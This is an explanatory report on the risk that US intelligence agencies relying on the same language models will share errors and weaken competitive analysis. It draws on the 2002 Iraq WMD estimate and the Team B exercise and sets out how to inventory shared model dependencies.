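# When many intelligence agencies rely on the same AI model: shared errors, competitive analysis and mixing models

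## Why agencies analyse the same question separately, and what a shared AI model could change

In competitive analysis, two or more intelligence agencies or teams answer the same question separately, so that one can expose another's errors. Governments deliberately pay for this duplicated work because intelligence evidence is patchy, some of it comes from people who want to deceive, and an analyst who has settled on one reading of it will have trouble seeing that reading's flaws.

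Separate analysis works only to the extent that the agencies reason independently. Their analysts are beginning to use language models ("models" for short), AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise and draft. If several agencies use the same model, or models that fail in the same way, the result is an analytic monoculture, in which agencies that are meant to judge separately make the same mistake for the same reason. Readers of their reports may then take the agreement as confirmation.

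### How a joint assessment comes about

The United States is the obvious example because it has so many intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), in written questions to Jay Clayton before he became Director of National Intelligence, counted 18 across six federal departments and two independent agencies. The number of separate judgements on, say, a foreign missile programme is much smaller, because some agencies mainly collect intelligence or build and run satellites.

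The agencies also produce joint assessments on important questions. The best-known kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, for which the National Intelligence Council, a body under the Director, is responsible. The Congressional Research Service report *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* describes the council as some 18 senior analysts and policy experts (the match with the number of agencies is a coincidence).

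An estimate usually starts with a request from senior officials, commanders or congressional leaders. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the National Intelligence Council's officer for the subject then writes terms of reference, which set out the key questions, the drafters and the timetable, and sends them to the agencies for comment. Analysts write a draft, which the Council critiques. Agency representatives then go through it line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* adds that the CIA's clandestine service checks the reporting for doubtful sources. Finally, the heads of the agencies formally consider the estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*.

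In this procedure, the agencies all react to a single draft instead of each writing an estimate and then comparing them. Any independence in the result must therefore come from what each agency thought before the discussion, and from its willingness to keep disagreeing.

An agency that disagrees with the joint assessment can record a formal dissent. This rule goes back at least to October 1950, when General Walter Bedell Smith, then head of the CIA, told the other agencies' chiefs that he could not oblige them to join him on a disputed point. They could concur or set out their own view in a footnote to his text. A later CIA description of the process confirms that any agency may dissent from any or all parts of an estimate, and that policymakers stay out of the drafting. If the same model has shaped both the draft and the views that the agencies bring to the meeting, they may have no disagreement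 to record.

The Council itself is poorly placed to catch this. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* reports that Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, claimed to have dismissed 30 per cent of the Director's staff, some 500 people, and that several of the Council's senior staff reportedly left in June 2026. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Senator Bennet called the Council's staffing "depleted", and Clayton promised a review. By November Clayton was asking some of the dismissed employees to come back, according to an NBC News report relayed by Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). With fewer senior readers, the Council is less likely to notice that three agencies' papers rest on the same odd inference.

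In Britain, by contrast, a standing staff in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, drafts joint assessments for the Joint Intelligence Committee. The heads of the intelligence agencies sit on that committee with senior officials from the policy departments, whom the American procedure would keep out. The committee works towards an agreed text and as a rule prints no dissenting footnotes, so most of the challenge happens in discussion before a paper goes out. If the central drafting staff used a faulty model, it could affect every paper at once, but nobody would mistake its output for the agreement of several separate agencies. That mistake is more likely under the American system.

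### The common standards

American analysts follow a common set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces it to a law Congress passed in 2004, after the faulty 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to the official page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007 and were reapproved in 2015 and 2023.

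James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), in January 2015; ODNI is short for the Director's office. The directive contains five standards: analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, informed by all available sources, and in line with nine further standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of the profession. Four of its provisions bear on shared error:

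- Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, each tied to a range. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent, "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Two agencies' judgements are therefore comparable, at least roughly.
- Confidence is a separate matter from likelihood. It concerns how good the evidence and the logic are, and an analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.
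- Products should identify and weigh plausible alternative explanations, above all where uncertainty is large or where an improbable event would have grave results.
- Where two agencies differ significantly, analysts should consider the difference fully and bring it to the customer's attention.

The directive's grounds for confidence include the amount and quality of the source material and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but not agreement with another agency. Readers still treat agreement as a reason for more confidence, which is justified only if the other agency reached its conclusion independently.

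McMahon observed in 2024 that the directive did not explicitly address technology's role in analysis. He proposed a passage that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain it. Clayton has committed to the directive as it stands. Even McMahon's passage would leave a gap, because the agencies evaluate their work one product at a time. Three papers can each cite their sources properly, weigh alternatives and use the right words for probability, and still share a mistake. An evaluator who reads only one of them cannot tell whether it is independent of the others.

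### What a language model does for an analyst

The simplest use is search, in which an analyst asks a question in ordinary language and the system finds the relevant reports. Often the system then passes the reports to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit rates such systems as exceptionally good at quick overviews of long documents. It also notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources.

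AI could also sort reports for analysts. *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* reports that Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, has described a future in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) have gone through the overnight reporting before the analyst's first coffee. This would be convenient, but their sorting would also determine which reports the analyst doesn't read.

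Summary and translation involve more judgement than they appear to. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team's subject ran through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says he drove "evasively" replaces those three facts with a judgement. An analyst who sees only the summary may never learn that there was a judgement to dispute, and if analysts at three agencies get the same word from the same model, they will start from the same suspicion. Translation requires similar judgement wherever a phrase in the original is ambiguous.

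Models also propose hypotheses and write drafts. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April 2026 speech that the agency would put classified AI assistants into its analytic platforms over the next few years. The assistants will draft key judgements, edit for clarity and triage large volumes of material, according to Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*. Ellis also disclosed that one of the agency's more than 300 AI projects in 2025 had produced an intelligence report entirely by machine, according to Ujasusi Blog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026).

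The assistants are also meant to check work against the tradecraft standards. A model can detect whether a draft contains a section on alternatives, but it is harder to detect whether the right alternative is missing. A model that omits an alternative while drafting may also miss it while checking.

### Correlated errors, in numbers

Errors are correlated when they occur on the same questions more often than independent errors would. They are often in the same direction too. An invented example shows why this matters here.

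Three agencies might answer the same yes-or-no questions, each getting one in five wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.8 per cent of questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share every error, all three will be wrong on 20 per cent, which is 25 times as often. Each agency's own error rate is the same in both cases, so an inspector who graded them separately would not detect the difference.

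The middle case is more realistic. Suppose a common cause misleads all three agencies on one question in ten, that this accounts for half of each agency's errors, and that the rest are independent.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency is wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All three are wrong together | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% | 100% |
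| They are right, given that they agree | 98.5% | 86% | 80% |

The bottom row shows that when three independent agencies agree, the chance that they are right rises from 80 per cent to 98.5 per cent. If the agencies share every error, their agreement doesn't raise that chance at all, yet the two cases look the same to a reader who sees only that the agencies agree. Sharing even half their errors removes most of the benefit, with agreement adding only six percentage points.

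A good shared model may still make every agency more accurate. Suppose three agencies, each wrong in 20 per cent of cases and independently of the others, adopt a model that cuts their error rate to 5 per cent but leaves them all making the same errors. A customer who follows the majority would then be wrong in 5 per cent of cases, down from 10.4. But unanimous mistakes, which reach the customer with no dissent, would rise from 0.8 per cent of cases to 5. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how much harm a unanimous mistake does, which can be a great deal when the question is about war.

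Even without AI, agencies that use the same informant or start from the same assumption have correlated errors. The figures above are only arithmetic, and finding out how often real models err together requires measurement.

### Pfaff's warning and her remedy

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, raised this worry in a short note on generative AI, published in June 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. The views are her own, not the government's.

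Pfaff argues that earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis, through more sensors, more data and faster processing, while analysts still did the interpreting. In her account, generative AI takes part in the interpreting from early on, when someone frames the problem and lays out the options, and it can re-enter the reasoning repeatedly. She concludes that analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and that junior analysts may lose the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn to judge. AI may also narrow the range of thought, she argues, by pushing analysts towards the most common or mainstream interpretation, which conflicts with standards that encourage dissent and devil's advocacy.

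She recommends that agencies record what the AI contributed and which prompts produced it; protect dissent and other human-centred methods; use multiple models together with human judgement, so that the tools do not all lead towards the same answer; train analysts in the limits of AI; and keep audit logs and conduct reviews so they can trace a bad assessment to its origin. She covers the third recommendation, her remedy for monoculture, in two sentences.

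Pfaff argues all this without an experiment, a comparison of models or an example of two agencies going wrong together because of a shared tool. A researcher named Dehghani shares the suspicion, telling Defense One (2026) that models favour the most likely and "idealized" responses, which can discourage experienced analysts from the intuitive leaps that catch rare exceptions. This is an expert's opinion about a mechanism, and it was not based on a test of intelligence analysts either. Because the mainstream reading is usually correct, a pull towards it could improve the average report. The harm would come in the few cases where the consensus is wrong, which are the cases for which governments keep more than one agency.

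The remedy also assumes that different models lean in different directions, which Pfaff does not examine. If models from several developers all favour the same conventional reading, an agency that consults three of them will get that reading three times and probably become more confident in it.

### Losing a supplier and sharing its mistakes

Discussions of "vendor dependency" often conflate two risks. One is losing access to the model because the supplier goes bankrupt, falls out with the government, raises its price or withdraws the version in use. The other is that agencies using the same model will share its mistakes. Agencies would notice lost access the same day, but a shared mistake may go unnoticed for years because the model keeps running and the agencies all agree.

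Losing access to a model and sharing its errors also require different remedies. An agency can guard against loss of access by keeping a copy of the model on its own machines, but if every agency keeps a copy of the same model, they all share its errors. Using a second contractor does not reduce shared errors either if both contractors install a model from the same developer, the organisation that trained it. Even models from different developers may have the same blind spots. Conversely, an agency whose only model comes from a developer that no other agency uses adds to the variety of models across agencies, but it is still exposed to the loss of its one supplier. Buying from several vendors is therefore a sound way to guard against loss of access, but it may or may not reduce shared errors.

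### What an assessor has to find out

Judging whether a monoculture exists, and what to do about it, requires answering six questions in order, because each answer affects how to interpret the next.

1. How independent were the agencies' judgements before they used AI? Without this, old habits of agreement will look like the work of the model.
2. Which agencies, and which tasks, now depend on the same model, including models inside contractors' products that carry another name?
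3. Do models from different developers make different mistakes on questions of the kind analysts face?
4. When a model is wrong, does the error survive the analyst, the reviewer and the coordination meeting, and end up in the judgement?
5. If it does, which models should go to which agencies or tasks, and what accuracy would the government give up for the variety?
6. When models disagree about the same evidence, how often is that a sign of real error, and who has to act on it?

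## Judging how independent the agencies were before AI

An assessor who finds American intelligence agencies agreeing in 2026 needs to know how often they agreed before they had language models, and whether they agreed then for separate reasons.

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction is a good case to examine because two inquiries later reconstructed who had believed what, and why. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had finished judging the pre-war evidence. The other inquiry was a presidential commission, the WMD Commission, which reported in 2005 and presented its findings on Iraq in its *Case Study*.

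The Commission concluded that the estimate's main judgements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were all wrong. The agencies had argued about the nuclear evidence, and the dissenters were right about its most important item, a consignment of aluminium tubes, but nobody dissented on the main biological evidence.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Iraq could have wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin very fast to enrich uranium, or for the bodies of small artillery rockets.

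The CIA decided that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. The CIA became more confident when the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, judged that the tubes would make poor rockets. This looked like independent expert confirmation, but the Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that the rocket used the same alloy. The Energy Department had published the rocket's measurements in August 2001, in reports that the Center's analysts said they never received.

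The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Its nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge found that a centrifuge with rotors of this diameter would work, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce one weapon a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department pointed out that no country trying to acquire a bomb had ever run so many. It also checked the claim that Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances.

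The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) joined the dissent. Its statement in the declassified part of the estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), shows that it relied on the Energy Department's engineering analysis. It also cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to keep the purchase secret. The two dissents were therefore only partly independent.

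| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes | The tubes, supported by other purchases |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes | Other purchases, regrouped scientists, activity at suspect sites, reports of uranium deals in Africa |
| INR | Far more likely for rockets | The evidence was inadequate to say so | The Energy Department's engineering and its own reading of the purchases |
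| Post-war finding | No, most likely for rockets | No, not after 1991 | Searches, documents and interviews in Iraq |

The post-war findings come from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion. It did find some inconsistencies. Shortly before the war, for instance, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import the expensive ones. The Group attributed this largely to inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

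### Why the correct dissent changed so little

The estimate's main nuclear judgement was that "in the view of most agencies" Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programme. The agencies included their disagreements in the estimate, as Directive 203 would now require. But the Energy Department's dissent on the tubes was one sentence in brackets, and INR's appeared at the end of the Key Judgments and in an annex.

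The biggest problem was that the Energy Department agreed with the CIA and the DIA that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but for different reasons. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tube evidence but thought the rest was enough. Counting both sides as votes for the same conclusion hid the fact that neither found the other's argument sufficient. The WMD Commission suggested that a plain statement of each agency's reasoning might have exposed this.

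Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the department "the only consistent bright spot", which is fair to its engineering. The Commission was harsher about the department's overall position, because the evidence other than the tubes was thin and the reports of a uranium deal with Niger rested on forged documents. The department's own analyst told the Commission that it hadn't wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program, but that nobody had put it under political pressure. The department's expertise gave it an independent view of the tubes, but apparently not of whether Iraq was rebuilding the program.

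Expertise also carried no extra weight in the coordination meeting. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, sided with the CIA on the tubes. A senior official complained to the Commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even when one of them clearly knew more about a subject.

Most analysts had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the analysts did not want to be fooled again, so they treated evidence that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

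Haste may also have played a part. A senator had asked for the estimate within three weeks, and the agencies held one long coordination session instead of several. The inter-agency committee that dealt with technical nuclear disputes never met in those weeks to discuss the tubes. The officials who led the drafting said more time would not have changed the conclusions, and they were probably right, given how firmly the CIA held its view.

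Senior policymakers knew about the dispute because the CIA told them about it, while dismissing the rocket explanation. Administration officials played down the dissents in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The estimate was much firmer on biological weapons. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed them, largely because they believed it had mobile facilities for making biological agents. The Key Judgments contain no dissent on this point.

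Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, whom the National Security Archive (2007) later identified as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, he talked to Germany's intelligence service, which passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT (human intelligence) Service, and from there it reached the CIA. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

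Defense HUMINT saw its role as passing on the source's reports and left analysts to decide whether he was truthful. The analysts could not question him, so they checked whether his account was technically plausible and fitted what they already knew, and it passed both checks. The estimate called him "credible", but its drafters apparently meant only that his claims were technically possible.

The agencies also thought that three other sources had confirmed his account, though each had supplied only one report. One later retracted his statement. Another was a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts still used it in the estimate. The drafters attributed the judgement to multiple sources, so readers could not tell that about 97 per cent of the reports came from one person.

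Some people in the CIA had doubts. An American official who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence for the biological weapons case.

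In December 2002, one of the chief's subordinates argued heatedly with an analyst from the CIA's weapons centre about whether to rely on Curveball. The analyst won, partly because the official who had called the meeting considered her the expert on the case. The CIA had not shared the operational messages about Curveball's behaviour with other agencies, so their analysts had much less reason to doubt him.

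The error then spread to assessments of chemical weapons. A senior chemical-weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed this, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of mobile laboratories. Two suspicious trailers turned out to be for making hydrogen. Travel records showed that Curveball had been out of Iraq when he claimed to have been at a biological weapons site, and the CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

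### What made the difference

Having separate offices helped with the tubes because the Energy Department had its own engineers and measurements, but it did not help with the mobile laboratories because every agency relied on the same informant. A language model that several agencies use would be a similar shared input.

This lesson needs some care because the two cases behind it differ in other ways. Engineers could measure and spin a tube, but no American could interview Curveball until 2004. Separate expertise was also not always reliable. The Army's rocket specialists had a separate office and the right speciality, but they were wrong about the rockets, which made the tubes dispute worse.

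Agency boundaries are also a poor guide to who had separate evidence. The people who doubted Curveball worked for the same agency as the analysts who believed him, but they had talked to the foreign service and read about his behaviour. An assessor should therefore ask what each group of analysts knew that the others did not, even within one agency.

Both errors rested on an assumption that nearly everyone shared. The Senate committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme (CNN, 2004). The WMD Commission found that agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 2001, whereas the problem in the Iraq case was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". Allied governments gave little protection against this, because their services had exchanged reports without naming the sources and could mistake one informant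 for several.

### Team B and competition for its own sake

The Commission wanted more competitive analysis, including groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The best-known American attempt, in 1976, shows how this can go wrong.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wanted a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed over his top analysts' objections. According to the Military Wiki's *Team B*, 16 outside experts examined the same secret data the agencies used for their annual estimate. One team studied low-altitude air defence, another studied the accuracy of long-range missiles, and the third studied Soviet policy and objectives. The agencies' own analysts were Team A, and "Team B" has come to mean the third outside team.

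Harvard professor Richard Pipes led that group. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists William Van Cleave, Seymour Weiss, Paul Wolfowitz and Generals John Vogt and Daniel Graham among those present. It also records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes a critic who objected that every member had made a career of viewing the Soviet Union "with alarm".

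Team B concluded that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet objectives and intentions. It blamed problems within the intelligence system, including rivalry between agencies and a habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. A critique in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but accepts Team B's central complaint that analysts put too little effort into understanding how the Russians thought and what lay behind their military policy.

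Claims about a government's ultimate aims are hard to settle. Later evidence can show how accurate a missile was, but people can argue indefinitely about what Soviet leaders wanted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the A-B Team exercise, *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives*, includes separate views from three committee members, Gary Hart, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop.

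Team B still has defenders. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years later, presents the exercise as part of the move away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one. This is evidence that Team B had influence, but not that it was right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) makes the better argument that some of the analytical faults Team B described still affect American assessments. If so, the exercise was a useful review of methods even if it overstated the Soviet threat.

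The WMD Commission similarly thought that bringing in outsiders was healthy, and that the mistake was failing to appoint a Team C to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker than either side believed.

The choice of members also limited what anyone could learn from the result. If a team would have objected whatever the evidence, no one can learn anything about the evidence from the fact that it objected, although its arguments may still be good. The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes was more informative because its engineers could have found that the tubes suited centrifuges. The same reasoning counts against choosing an AI model because it gives the answer someone wants.

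### What to record as a baseline

A baseline should come from estimates that the agencies finished before their analysts had language models. The assessor can start by counting the key judgements in each estimate and noting which agencies dissented from each judgement. Dissent has to be counted separately for each judgement, because a large amount across the whole estimate does not mean that every judgement was challenged. The official in charge of the 2002 estimate's nuclear section pointed out that the estimate contained at least 15 pages of alternative views, about a sixth of its length, but these did not prevent the error about mobile laboratories.

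Some disagreements also never appear as printed dissents. Chemical-weapons analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center believed that Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agents, while the estimate said 100 to 500. They couldn't attend the coordination meeting, so they asked colleagues to support their points, but no dissent was printed. The analysts accused the official running the process of deliberately omitting their view. The Commission rejected the accusation because the Center and the DIA, which represented it, had had several chances to object. An assessor needs the agencies' comments on early drafts, as well as the final text, to find such cases.

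Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee does not normally print dissents, but it was more cautious about the tubes than the American majority. It noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

It is harder to establish whether dissents proved right, and the assessor should score each claim separately. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrong about the wider programme. INR was right to find the nuclear case unconvincing, but it still believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities. The Commission judged the dissents in the 2002 estimate, including one by Air Force intelligence on the purpose of Iraq's drones, to be at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. But this estimate is famous because the majority was wrong. A fair success rate for dissents would have to include estimates that turned out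 well, in which the dissenters may have been wrong.

To check for shared sources, the assessor should trace each key judgement back to the people, intercepts or images behind it, and count those instead of the reports. This was difficult in 2002 because analysts could not tell from most CIA reports whether several came from the same informant. The CIA began using fuller source descriptions in September 2004. The assessor should also record which agencies had tested the evidence themselves and which had accepted another agency's finding, as INR did with the engineering of the tubes.

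The WMD Commission cites an employee survey from April 2004 in which 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23 per cent in surveys of the CIA's whole analytic directorate. The centre's lower figure is not very reassuring, because two analysts had to leave the centre after pressing it to correct its errors on Iraq. Still, the question is easy to ask again, and the answers could help to show whether a fall in dissent comes from management or from shared tools.

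The samples will be small. Suppose that agencies dissented from 20 of 100 key judgements before they adopted a model and from 12 of 100 afterwards. Even if nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Dissents also tend to cluster within an estimate, which makes the real uncertainty larger. An assessor will therefore need many estimates, or will have to rely more on the sources and early drafts, where a single case can show whether two agencies had separate reasons for agreeing.

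## Finding where agencies depend on the same model

Curveball's reports passed through two governments before most American analysts saw them, and the analysts could not easily tell how much of their evidence came from one man. It can be just as hard to tell which model an AI tool uses. Analysts usually see the name of a contractor's product, but the model that writes the answers may come from a developer that also supplies other agencies. An assessor therefore needs an inventory of the components of each agency's tools.

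### Building the inventory

Procurement offices can list contracts, but a contract shows only which tools analysts may use. A better inventory lists each agency's tasks separately, such as translating intercepts or drafting key judgements, starting with those that feed joint assessments. For each task, the assessor asks analysts which tool they actually use, then traces it through its layers to the underlying model.

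| Layer | What to record | What can happen if two agencies share it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's product | Its name and every model it can call | Both inherit the contractor's choice of model and settings |
| Developer | Who trained the model | Similar training may leave similar blind spots |
| Model version | The exact version and its installation date | The same question tends to get the same wrong answer |
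| Fine-tuning data | The examples, and who chose them | Different models pick up the same habits |
| Document search index | Its collections, last update and ranking method | Both miss the same documents |
| Standard prompts | The full wording, including hidden instructions | Both start from the same framing |
| Cloud host | The provider and the models it offers | Both lose service together and choose from the same menu |

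Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples, such as old reports that managers thought were good. The index is the catalogue a search tool uses to find documents. Standard prompts are instructions that a product adds to every question, often without showing them to the analyst. For example, an instruction to give the most likely explanation first could push any model towards the conventional interpretation.

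The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June directive on AI in national security, defines the "AI technology stack" as covering hardware and cloud services, data pipelines and labelling, models, security measures, and applications. An assessor can use these terms for most of the inventory, but the definition doesn't mention search indexes or prompts.

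A product's name doesn't reliably show which model it uses. A contractor can send quick summaries to a cheap model and long drafts to an expensive one, or replace the model in a routine update. Each entry therefore needs a date, and the product's logs should record which version answered each request. A contractor may also adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and sell it under a new name. Models from different developers may also share errors, because a developer can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation.

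If a contractor refuses to disclose the model, the assessor can ask two products the same few dozen obscure questions. If both give the same wrong answer, such as the name of a colonel who doesn't exist, they may well share a model. Search tools are easier to compare, because the assessor can run the same queries through both and count how many documents they have in common.

The assessor then compares the agencies in pairs, task by task, and notes each layer they share. A shared layer is only a reason to look further. Two agencies using the same model version will tend to get the same wrong answers unless their documents and prompts differ a lot, but two that share only a cloud host may have no errors in common.

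A shared host can still limit the choice of models. American agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to a May 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were in short supply on the classified networks, so the CIA, the NSA and others had trouble testing or using them. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. A hardware shortage could lead several agencies to use the same model without anyone planning it. The White House approved $9 billion for more chips, subject to Congress's approval, but building the classified data centres would take much longer.

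### Two invented examples

Suppose one agency translates intercepts with a tool from one contractor, while another agency summarises the same intercepts with an assistant from a different contractor. An officer says in one message that his units will "go out" on Thursday, which in his dialect can mean leaving the barracks or going off duty. The translation tool translates this as "deploy", and the assistant's summary mentions a deployment on Thursday. Both products use the same version of the same model, so the summary adds little evidence that the translation is right, even though the two agencies' analysts have not seen each other's work.

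Two agencies may also use models from different developers but search the same index. The index represents the meaning of each report as a list of numbers, and the search tool gives the model the ten reports closest to the analyst's question. Suppose an informant reports that missiles left a depot but calls them "the long trucks", as people there do. His report ranks sixtieth, so neither model receives it. Both models write that there is no reporting of any movement, and readers think two agencies have checked independently.

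A second way of searching might help here, but adding a third model would not. A shared index could also keep returning a discredited report to every agency, much as a report from a known fabricator stayed in circulation before the Iraq war.

### What is publicly known

Outsiders can fill in very little of this inventory. In May 2024, for example, the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using the CIA's Osiris tool to summarise unclassified material and ask questions about it. Osiris drew on models from several companies, which the CIA would not name. An outsider who knew that two agencies both used Osiris still could not tell whether they were using the same model.

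The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said more about suppliers in his speech of 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, and that it was looking to diversify across vendors to keep its freedom to operate. The article does not identify the models behind the planned AI coworkers. Ellis also expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The inventory would then need an entry for each agent, since agents in one team could run on the same model or different ones.

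On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, installing a model on government machines or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA already used.

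The best-documented case is the NSA's experimental use of Mythos. Officials told the New York Times the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This is hacking and security work, so it is not evidence that a model is shaping intelligence assessments.

The NSA's plans for sorting intercepts matter more here. In September, David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" of what it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Other agencies rely on the NSA for intercepts, so if its model sets aside an important message, the CIA's analysts may never see it, whichever model they use. The inventory should therefore include the tools of agencies that collect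 intelligence, even if they write few assessments.

The Pentagon's much larger system, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The DIA and the NSA belong to the department, but the user count does not show how many intelligence analysts use the portal, what they use it for or which of the three models they choose.

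The agencies are also sharing more of the infrastructure and security approvals behind AI models. In March, Defense One (2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence's office was setting up a shared repository of security authorisations and working towards sharing classified commercial cloud services with the Pentagon. If agencies can rely on each other's security checks, the easiest product to adopt will often be one that another agency already has.

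Less is public about allied agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, and that its British counterparts had said they also had access to it. Sharing a model for finding software flaws need not affect intelligence assessments. But if British and American analysts used the same model to interpret reports, Britain's agreement with an American judgement would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

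The exact model versions, fine-tuning data, indexes and prompts used on classified networks are not public, and much of the reporting on the NSA relies on anonymous officials. Nobody outside government can tell from this evidence whether an analytic monoculture exists. Anyone assessing this would need to see the contracts and logs and spend time with the analysts.

### Rules that pull both ways

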